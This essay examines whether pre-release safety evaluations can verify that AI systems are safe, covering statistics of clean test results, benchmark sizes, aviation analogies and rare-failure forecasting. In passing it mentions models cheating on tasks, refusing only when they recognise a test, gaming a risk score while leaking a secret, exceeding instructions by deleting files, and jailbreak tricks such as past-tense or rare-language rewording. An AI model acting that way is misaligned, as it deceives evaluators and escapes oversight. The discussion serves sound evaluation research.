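# Whether safety evaluations before release can verify that an AI system is safe

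## What is a safety evaluation, and what would count as verifying safety?

A safety evaluation is a planned test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. The aim is to judge the system's risks. The companies that build large general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run such tests before releasing a new model and often publish some of the results with it in a document called a system card. Often the published result is that testers looked for a particular failure, such as usable help with a biological weapon, and did not find it.

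The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research on AI risks, notes that companies and governments partly rely on evaluations when they make highly consequential decisions about releases. Yet people can take a clean result to mean different things: that the system is safe, that it fails less often than some stated figure, or only that these tests, run in this way, did not find a failure. A clean result always supports the last of these claims. Any stronger claim needs further argument, and how much it needs depends on the claim.

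### Who tests, and what they look for

Developers test their models in-house and bring in outside organisations, mostly small nonprofits such as METR, which studies what AI systems can do on their own, and SecureBio, which tests their knowledge of biology. Academics and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov, who works on evaluation standards, described a cycle in which developers test a model, fix the problems they find, test again, and then decide whether to release it. In late September 2026, executives of six large AI companies signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, which no law requires them to do.

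Outside testers often have little time. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. System cards can also give little detail about how testers reached their results, which greatly affects what a reader can infer from them.

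The tests come in several types. A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something, such as carry out a cyberattack or plan a laboratory procedure. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Others are uplift studies, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without. To find out the most a model can do, a practice researchers call elicitation, evaluators may give it tools and careful prompts, or test a version that lacks the usual training to refuse.

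A propensity evaluation measures how a model tends to behave when it has a choice. Evaluators might give it a programming task along with an easy way to cheat, run the scenario many times, and count how often it cheats.

Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system fails. Red teamers adapt as they go, dropping whatever does not work. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, cites a competition whose entrants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in public use. Red teaming has no single fixed procedure. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes it as an ordinary empirical test with adversarial goals, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) says its outcome can depend on who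 is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get, and whether the model has tools.

These methods can all test for the same risk, such as a model writing malicious software. In a capability evaluation, testers remove the model's refusals and check whether the software it writes works. In a propensity evaluation, they test the version the public will get and count how often it writes such software during its tasks. Red teamers take that same version and reword a request for malicious software until the model complies or they run out of time.

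### Three kinds of claim

"The model is safe" is too vague to test as it stands. Engineers normally write a specification, a definite statement of how the system should behave, and then check the system against it. This check is called verification. Validation is the separate matter of whether the specification was the right one. The *Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio and colleagues, defines verification fairly broadly in its glossary, covering "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification, and discusses red teaming under that heading.

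In a stricter sense, verifying a claim means establishing, to a stated standard, that it holds over the whole range it covers. Readers probably have this sense in mind when they see a safety claim described as "verified". Whether a test can verify a claim in this sense depends on the form of the claim.

One success is enough to verify the claim that a model can do X, provided that others can reproduce it. If a model breaks into a test server, and does it again on a fresh copy, then it can break into that server. Repeating the test is meant to rule out a fluke, a leaked answer or a fault in the scoring. The model must also have succeeded at X itself, not just at a related task. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that models can get multiple-choice questions right by shortcuts, so a high score on a quiz about hacking is weaker evidence of hacking ability than a hacked machine.

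**"The model fails less than once in N uses."** Testing can support this claim to a stated confidence. Evaluators draw cases at random from the uses in question, count the failures, and calculate how likely so few failures would be if the true rate were as high as one in N. The calculation is simple, but drawing the sample is hard because nobody has a list of what people will ask before a model is released. That may be a large part of why Bengio and colleagues say in the same report that computer scientists cannot yet give the robust, quantified assurances that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide.

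**"The model never does X."** No sample can establish this claim, because it covers every case and a sample leaves some out. One reproduced failure is enough to disprove it. "The model cannot do X" resembles a claim about capability, but it belongs here too because it means that no prompt, tool or amount of effort would ever elicit X. The most dangerous performance that evaluators have seen is only a lower bound on what the model could do.

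The difference between a low failure rate and "never" matters in practice because so many people use these systems. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them sent a single request, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 700 failures a week. That is probably tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but it may not be if they are working instructions for a weapon, which is the kind of harm people most want ruled out.

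### Why passes do not add up to "never"

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that observations can refute a universal statement but cannot prove it. A black swan refutes the statement that all swans are white, but a white swan doesn't prove it, since we could easily see a white one even if black ones exist somewhere. Popper called a theory *corroborated* if it had survived serious attempts to refute it. Corroboration in this sense describes only how the theory has done so far, and by itself gives no assurance about how it will do next.

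Critics, including Wesley Salmon, replied that this leaves people with no reason to rely on a well-tested theory when something practical depends on the next case. A release decision is practical in this sense. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) take a milder view in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. They hold that confirming observations make a hypothesis more probable, and that more numerous and varied observations raise the probability further, but never demonstrate that the hypothesis is true. That seems closer to how evaluators talk. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks to serve some long-term goal. He also said that it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the settings the testers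 used. Both remarks can be true if the evidence makes his conclusion more probable without verifying it.

Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), using the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2 to the power of 54 possible multiplications, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can try only a negligible fraction, so they may miss whole classes of critical cases. But users need every result they rely on to be correct, and nobody knows in advance which multiplications they will need. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

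A language model is much harder to test than the multiplier. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10 to the power of 94 possible inputs just 20 tokens long, and real inputs can run to many thousands of tokens. Language models also usually choose their words with some randomness, whereas a working multiplier returns the same product each time, so one good answer to an input does not show that the model will always answer that input well.

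Dijkstra's slogan needs a qualification, as the software writer Hillel Wayne explains in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has only a few possible inputs, testing all of them can prove it correct, and even partial testing can rule out bugs for the inputs tried. Testers can therefore defend a claim that a program never fails by limiting it to the cases they tested, but the limited claim is mostly useless to someone who will enter different inputs. Dijkstra himself concluded that the only hope lies in looking inside the mechanism instead of treating it as a black box, an approach that leads towards formal proof.

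Spelda and Stritecky apply the argument to language models. They start from Symons and Horner's work on conventional software, where even simple program logic produces exponentially many paths through the code, too many to test. Inferring the reliability of the whole program from the tested paths is an inductive prediction. It depends on assumptions about how errors are distributed over the untested paths, and nobody knows that distribution. Spelda and Stritecky argue that, for the same reason, a limited sample of a model's responses cannot provide verifiable guarantees that the model will behave well on all future occasions.

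This is right for "never" claims but goes somewhat too far for claims about rates. An evaluator who samples at random from real uses can estimate the error rate without knowing where the errors are, just as a pollster with a random sample does not need to know where in the country the dissenters live. But the estimate holds for future uses only if they resemble the ones sampled. Ordinary use may do so, at least for a while. An attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail, so the error rate in a random sample has little to do with the attacker's rate of success.

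### Open systems

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz were writing about computer simulations of groundwater and rock chemistry, which agencies were using to judge, for instance, whether a proposed nuclear waste repository would stay safe. Their thesis is that verification is possible only in a closed system, one in which every component is independently established and known to be correct. Proofs in mathematics qualify. A simulation of an aquifer does not, because its inputs are partly unknown, its measurements rest on assumptions, and conditions may change after the modellers have finished. A good match with the data leaves a further problem: more than one model could have produced the same match, and two errors may have cancelled out. To conclude from the match that the model is true is to commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent. (If it rains, she stays at home; she is at home;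 therefore it is raining.)

Oreskes and colleagues mention artificial intelligence only in passing, as another field where the same may hold, and their argument applies to it less directly than it seems to. An aquifer simulation represents an aquifer, but AI testers work with the same model that people will use. The counterpart of the simulation is the evaluation, which uses a set of prompts or a mock office to represent deployment. Deployment is the open system here, with its millions of users, unfamiliar tools and attackers. The worry about rival explanations also applies, since a model that reliably refuses and a model that refuses only when it recognises a test produce the same transcript.

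Their paper also warns about a procedure that closely resembles one used in AI development. Some hydrologists tuned a model on one part of their data and then compared it with the other part, a step they called verification. The match was usually poor, so they tuned the model again. Oreskes and colleagues argue that the supposed verification had then become part of the tuning. Spelda and Stritecky describe the same loop in language models. Red teamers find prompts that produce harmful answers, developers train the model further on those prompts, and the cycle repeats. If the model then refuses those prompts, this shows that the training worked on them, but it is poor evidence of how the model will respond to prompts that nobody has tried yet.

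Rykiel (1996) reviewed a dispute among ecologists over whether models can be validated. Some authors thought they can, while others thought they can only be invalidated. The disagreement is partly about words. Oreskes and her co-authors wanted to describe a model's fit to data in neutral terms, as good, fair or poor, because "verify" and "validate" encourage people to announce a positive result.

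### Ten refusals in a launch post

Even if no sample verifies a "never" claim, some samples are much stronger evidence than others. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gave Popper's idea of a serious attempt at refutation a form that can be checked. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data support a claim when the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. An example chosen to illustrate a claim is not a severe test, because it would probably have looked the same whether the claim was true or false.

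Suppose a company announces a model that it says refuses to help with cyberattacks, and the launch post shows ten requests, all refused. Suppose the model actually complies with one such request in twenty. Staff who tried 200 requests would have about 190 refusals to choose from, so they could still fill the post with ten refusals. They could do the same if the model complied half the time.

Evaluators could instead assemble 5,000 requests before anyone has seen an answer, draw 300 of them at random, and write down that the model passes if it complies with no more than three. A model that complies with one request in twenty would be expected to comply with about 15 of the 300, and its chance of passing would be less than one in 5,000. A model that complies with one request in 500 would pass more than 99% of the time. The sample has to be large as well as random. If evaluators drew only ten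 requests, the first model would refuse all ten about 60% of the time.

A reader can put four questions to any published result of this sort:

- Did the testers sample the cases, or pick them?
- Did they fix the pass mark beforehand?
- Would the test probably have failed had the claim been false?
- Does the claim go beyond the cases tested?

The most important question is whether the test would have failed, and the two before it mostly help to answer it. If the company sets the pass mark after seeing the results, it can dismiss three lapses, or thirty, as "rare edge cases". Picking cases can be legitimate, though. Red teamers pick every case they try, but they are trying to disprove the claim, so a skilled team that has had plenty of time and still found nothing has run a fairly severe test. How severe depends on whether such a team would normally find a flaw if there were one. Bengio and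 colleagues caution in the *International AI Safety Report* that bugs frequently escape red teams, especially teams with little access or few resources, so finding no risks does not mean that the risks are low. Hand-picking also does no harm when the claim is that a model *can* do something. A company that shows only its best result out of a thousand attempts has still shown that the thing is possible, if others can reproduce it.

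Generalizing beyond the cases tested is the easiest mistake to miss, because a test can be severe for one claim and barely test a slightly wider one. The 300 requests support a conclusion about the 5,000 they came from. If all 5,000 were in English and in the present tense, the result is little evidence of whether the model would refuse a harmful request put in the past tense or written in a language that is uncommon in its training data. The *International AI Safety Report* describes both tricks, and both have got past the safeguards of real models. Readers of a launch post could easily confuse the claim that the model refuses requests like these with the wider claim that it refuses to help with cyberattacks, which has not been severely tested.

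### When the failure itself is in doubt

In practice, people can also dispute whether a failed prediction refutes a hypothesis, because every prediction depends on both the hypothesis and assumptions about instruments, inputs and conditions, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, Oreskes and colleagues note, there is often no simple way to tell whether the hypothesis or one of these assumptions is at fault.

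Many of the auxiliary assumptions in an AI evaluation concern the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and scores what it does. Suppose an agent deletes files that its instructions told it to leave alone. That counts against the claim that the model never exceeds its instructions, unless the harness cut off the end of the instructions, the test item contradicted itself, or the scoring script mistook a temporary file for a protected one. Such errors could lie in any of the things that the *Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio and colleagues, says evaluation reports should document: the version of the system, its environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk.

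Evaluators can settle such a dispute by repeating the run and changing one possible cause at a time. If the agent still deletes the files when the instructions are complete, the test item is consistent and a person has read the transcript, few other explanations remain. A failure therefore has to be reproduced before it refutes a "never" claim, just as a claimed capability has to be reproduced.

Developers have a motive to examine failures more closely than passes. Earth scientists did the same without bad faith. Oreskes and colleagues observe that modellers typically keep working on a model until it fits. But a clean result depends on the test harness just as much as a failure does. If the tool that gives a model network access breaks without raising an error during a hacking test, no attack will succeed, and the system card will report a success rate of zero regardless of what the model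 can do.

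## How much does a test with no failures prove?

Suppose the test harness works, the scoring is right, and a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used public set. This result is evidence that the model is safe. Its strength depends on how many independent trials the testers ran and how rare failures must be for the model to be safe to release.

### The rule of three

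Let p be the model's true failure rate, the chance that it fails on a request drawn at random. It passes one request with probability 1 − p and all of n independent requests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the model would pass all n requests only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

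James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons to use it when a study of more than 30 patients reported no complications from an operation. For 520 prompts with no failures, the rule gives a 95% upper limit of 0.58% on the failure rate. The exact calculation gives 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts.

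The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above 0.57%, fewer than one in twenty tests of this size would find no failures. The probability that this model's rate is below 0.57% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate, since a perfect model would get the same 0.57%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the rule becomes more pessimistic when people combine several such bounds. Suppose a developer tests for ten kinds of harm, with 520 prompts each, and finds no failures. Adding up the bounds gives 5.7%. But if the ten failure rates summed to just 0.58%, there would already be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures in all ten tests, so the sum of the bounds is about ten times too high.

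### From a bound to a change of belief

The likelihood ratio, unlike a bound, measures how far a result should change a reader's mind. It is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. A ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a tenth of what they were.

Calculating the likelihood ratio requires assumed failure rates for an unsafe model and a safe one. Suppose an unsafe model fails on one request in 1,000 and a safe one never fails. The unsafe model gets through 520 requests without failing with probability 0.999⁵²⁰, or 0.59, and the safe model always does, so the likelihood ratio is 0.59. If a reader initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model was unsafe, the odds were 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 0.59 gives odds of 0.066, or a probability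 of about 6.2%.

If "safe" instead means a rate half as high, one failure in 2,000 requests, a safe model has a 0.77 probability of completing 520 requests without a failure. This definition is closer to what a developer claims when it says that a new model is safer than the last. Dividing 0.59 by 0.77 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which lowers the 10% suspicion that the model is unsafe only to 7.9%. The same transcripts are weaker evidence under this definition because a model that fails once in 1,000 requests and one that fails once in 2,000 would both usually pass.

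Changing the definition of "safe" cannot make up for a test that is too small. A safe model's chance of passing cannot exceed 100%, so if an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000, the ratio of its chance of passing 520 prompts to a safe model's can never be below 0.59. The failure rate that counts as unsafe matters much more. If it is one in 100 and a safe model never fails, the ratio is about 0.005, and a clean result lowers the 10% suspicion that the model is unsafe to 0.06%. If it is one in 100,000, the ratio is 0.995 and the suspicion hardly changes.

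The definition of "safe" matters most when the test finds a failure. One reproduced failure shows that a model is unsafe if "safe" means that it never fails. If "safe" means that it fails half as often as an unsafe model, one failure among the 520 has a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to about 15%, because a safe model also fails sometimes. A developer should choose one definition before the test, since it could otherwise use the strict one to describe clean results and the loose one to excuse failures.

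The 10% was an assumption too. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that "noninformative" priors, starting beliefs meant to avoid such assumptions by favouring no conclusion, can lead to conflicting conclusions when there are no failures. After 520 trials without a failure, for instance, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 0.19%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.10%. The paper argues for a prior that openly uses whatever people know, because it is "better to be candid than conservative".

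### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur's single-author preprint, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), applies this arithmetic to AI safety tests in general. The statistics are elementary, as Kaur says, and Kaur assumes the failure rates rather than measuring them, so the paper is useful for showing what follows from a given rate and sample size.

Kaur mostly compares a model that fails at some rate with one that fails half as often, and asks whether a clean result or a single failure would shift the odds between them more. In a test of 520 prompts, the two results shift the odds equally when the higher failure rate is about one in 750. At lower rates, the single failure is stronger evidence. Measured in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds, it provides 1.7 times as much evidence as the clean result at one in 1,000, and 266 times as much at one in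 100,000, where the clean result provides almost none.

For more common failures, a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure, and at a rate of one in 100 it is 1.4 times as strong. Kaur uses this to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. The argument is sound, but the comparison is easy to misunderstand. A model that fails on one request in 100 would fail about five times in 520, and a model that fails half as often would fail two or three times. A single failure is fewer than either, so it is also evidence for the safer model. Kaur notes that this happens whenever the higher rate is above about one in 375. A clean result outweighs a failure that favors the less safe model only when the higher rate is between one in 750 and one in 375. Above that range, both results favor the safer model, and the clean result favors it more strongly.

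The comparison also concerns only rates. Kaur agrees that a clean result says almost nothing about whether a model *can* produce some output.

The table gives Kaur's sample sizes, which are the numbers of prompts a model must pass without failure. In each row, the safer model fails half as often as the unsafe one.

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | To halve the odds of "unsafe" | To give the unsafe model under a 5% chance of passing | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut the odds a hundredfold |
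|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The 5% column uses the rule of three in reverse, starting from a failure rate and giving the number of prompts needed. In every column, a failure ten times rarer needs ten times as many prompts. How far the odds should fall before a developer releases a model is a separate question that depends on the consequences of being wrong.

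Kaur assumes that an evaluator could run at most 100,000 independent trials. With that limit, no clean result can even halve the odds once the unsafe rate drops below about one in 72,000, and Kaur concludes that evaluators should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of bigger benchmarks. The limit is a guess about budgets, though, and ten times as many trials would lower the threshold to about one in 720,000. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) similarly notes that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of missing it would be about 90%.

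Red teaming can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur shows that the strength of the evidence depends on the gap between how often a procedure finds a failure in unsafe models and how often it finds one in safe models. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would find a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it finds none, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or 0.11. If unsafe models fail on one prompt in 1,000 and safe models on one in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts with no failures to reach the same ratio. But if the campaign would also find a failure in 85% of safe models, finding none gives a ratio of 0.67, which is much weaker evidence of safety.

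These percentages are invented for illustration, and measuring real ones would require running the campaign on models with known flaws. Kaur also warns against counting each attack in a campaign as a trial. A red teamer who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would require a different person to start over without using anything from the first.

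### Eight public test suites

Kaur then checked the sizes of eight published test suites against these requirements. Seven have at least 299 prompts, so a model that fails on one request in 100 would have less than a 5% chance of passing with no failures. None is large enough to achieve this for a model that fails on one request in 1,000. Such a model would pass StrongREJECT (313 prompts) 73% of the time, AdvBench 59% of the time, and the largest of the eight (2,100 items) 12% of the time.

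Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the failure rate of one. If a developer cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a test with AdvBench would have only a 23% chance of detecting the improvement. Across test suites, that chance ranged from 15% for the smallest to 59% for the largest. Reaching 80%, the conventional target, would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. The suites do better when failures are more frequent, and half of them would reliably detect a drop from 8% to 4%.

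This audit uses only the size of each suite and does not assess the quality of the prompts. The eight suites also measure different things. The smallest, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts, which test whether a model refuses too much. The largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur acknowledges these differences but argues that the suites belong on one scale because people cite all of them to support the same kind of claim about release.

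### Related prompts and unfamiliar ones

These figures assume that the trials are independent and that the prompts resemble the uses in question. Real test sets often violate both assumptions.

Test writers often reword a small number of templates many times each. A model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others, so the twentieth version adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

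Fairly weak agreement is enough to do damage. With families of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and 520 prompts are worth about 274. With families of 25 it is 3.4, and they are worth about 153, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. If the versions always passed or failed together, 520 prompts in families of 25 would amount to about 21 trials, and the bound would be around 13%. (The design effect is an approximation here. Kaur recommends that evaluators report the exact bound for the raw count alongside a second bound from a model of the clustering.)

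Kaur's example of the problem is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The company tested 328 prompts and found four on which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal, so the 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But it sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and reported only how many prompts had gone wrong. On one of the four, about half of the sampled responses were bad. The failure rate per response can't be calculated from the published numbers, which matters because users receive individual responses.

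Test prompts that differ from real use are a worse problem, because a larger sample doesn't fix it. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and another well-known suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. Some gap is expected, because the collection mostly shows ordinary use and attack prompts ought to look different from ordinary questions. The test prompts might still resemble what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

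Developers can make tests more like ordinary use by drawing them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes tests built on the opening parts of past conversations, and reports that a public collection of chats was a much weaker substitute for a developer's own records. It also says that its forecasts hold only for the traffic it sampled. New tools, world events and seasons change what people ask, and a more capable model may attract new uses.

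### What aircraft and cars had already shown

Engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago, when software began to control aircraft. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this requirement is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. They asked whether anyone could show that a system met it.

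If failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer starts with no opinion about that rate, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has even odds of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another million hours is about 0.1%. To have even odds of running for another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

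Someone who already has good reason to trust the system can end up more confident than this, but most of that confidence comes from the prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini find that if engineers want to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, they essentially have to believe that conclusion before they start.

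Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Engineers could keep testing and fixing a program, and predict its final reliability from the trend. Butler and Finelli did this for an experimental program and calculated that it would need 17 bugs removed, assuming that it had to handle only one input a minute. Finding the last bug would take about 22 billion test inputs, or 42 years of testing at 1,000 times normal speed. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause the most failures tend to turn up first, so each later one is harder to find and less useful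 to fix. A fix can also introduce a new fault, in which case the program's earlier record of running without failures is no longer good evidence. Retraining a language model after red teaming carries the same risk.

Engineers could instead have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two versions agree on. Suppose each version receives one input a second and fails on one in a million. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together during an hour is about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli show that if they don't fail independently, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. Proving that the versions fail independently takes as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if it multiplied the failure rate of a model's refusals by that of a separate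 filter to estimate how often both fail, since a request worded cleverly enough to get past one may well get past the other.

Combining different kinds of evidence does not close the gap either. If ten earlier products built by the same method had all met the standard, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. That is useful support, but it is many orders of magnitude short of one in a billion. Aviation regulators went ahead without the proof. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's regulator certified the Airbus A320, which depends on software to fly, while the head of the regulator's avionics department admitted that the regulator could not fully verify that software.

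Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive self-driving cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, if it were about the same as for human drivers, would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could show whether self-driving cars cause fewer of them. Ladkin (2025) complained in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that the published paper cited neither of its two predecessors from aviation.

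Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because developers can run thousands of copies at once and get answers in seconds. Suppose again that each of the 700 million weekly users in the *International AI Safety Report* sends one request a week. Showing with 95% confidence that the model would average less than one failure a week would then require about 2.1 billion trials with no failures. That number is huge but not absurd, since people already query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. It would be harder to score 2.1 billion answers without missing a failure, and to find that many requests that resemble what people, including attackers, will send.

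### Can testers extrapolate from near misses?

The calculations so far count only passes and failures, not how close a model came to failing when it passed. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, it may refuse a request once and comply later, and Angell and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave five small models, of at most about 14 billion parameters, 313 plainly harmful requests with no tricks in the wording. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

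An automated judge scored the answers, 10,000 for each request. If it mistook an average of one in 10,000 harmless answers for a harmful one, it would flag about 63% of the requests even if the model never complied. Still, it seems right that a model that refuses a request often has a small probability of complying if asked again.

Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure that probability with fewer answers. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then sampled answers from the altered version. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This technique, called importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

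Once each request has a probability attached, testers can look for a trend even if they never saw a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, proposed this method. Suppose the most dangerous request in every ten has a one in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, the most dangerous in every hundred has a one in 10,000 chance, and the most dangerous in every thousand has a one in 100 chance. Written out, 100 million, 10,000 and 100 have 8, 4 and 2 zeros, so the number of zeros halves each time the pool of requests grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous request in 10,000 will produce a harmful answer one time in ten. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would very probably have produced no harmful answers.

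The method converts each request's probability p to a score, −log(−log p). It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and extends the line to the number of requests the model will receive in use. Extreme value theory, the statistics of floods and other record events, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across a wider range of settings, it was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the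 same help. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, and both sets of requests came from the same source. The researchers say they did not study what happens when users or attackers change what they ask.

The method gets more information from a clean test than the rule of three can, but it has to make assumptions about the part of the curve that nobody has observed. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), it assumes that the line stays straight all the way out to the rarest requests in deployment, and that the test includes the kinds of request that will turn out to be most dangerous. If one of those kinds is too rare to appear among 1,000 test requests but common enough to appear among a million real ones, the line describes only the other kinds, and the forecast may be far too low.

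They checked this on real messages to a chatbot, all labelled toxic, and measured failure by the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models and no more accurate for the larger ones. In one case, which they chose for its large error, they used 250 messages to predict the worst of 2,050 and were too low by a factor of about 60. An offensive first word is a much milder failure than instructions for a weapon, and the messages came from a single collection. Still, the forecast went wrong when predicting for fewer than ten times as many messages, and developers would want to predict for a thousand or a million times as many.

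Importance sampling doesn't remove this difficulty, because it cannot reveal a kind of request that is missing from the test. It does give a more accurate probability for each request in the test, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using such direct estimates in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change a request's probability by several orders of magnitude, so even a familiar request may have dangerous versions that the testers did not try.

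Schwarzer and Niekum's own solution is to train the model until the straight-line forecast fits. This cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and by a factor of about three on the toxic messages. The training needs a large sample of requests like those the model will receive in use, including the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that a model trained to lower its risk score may learn to do so without becoming safer, for example by leaking a secret in a later part of its reply that the score does not cover. They found no sign of this in the models they checked, but a developer using the method would need to check its own model, with measurements that played no part in the training.

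## Does failing to find a dangerous capability show that it is absent?

Testers may miss an ability that shows up only with prompts or tools they didn't try, however many requests they make. For example, a model could fail a hacking task 10,000 times under one set of instructions and succeed on its first attempt under another.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on a model's capability, but a failure sets no upper bound. Testers try only some prompts, tools and budgets, and nobody has a principled way to tell whether they found the best ones. Further training might also bring out more capability. Evaluators use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a test brought out and what the best effort would bring out.

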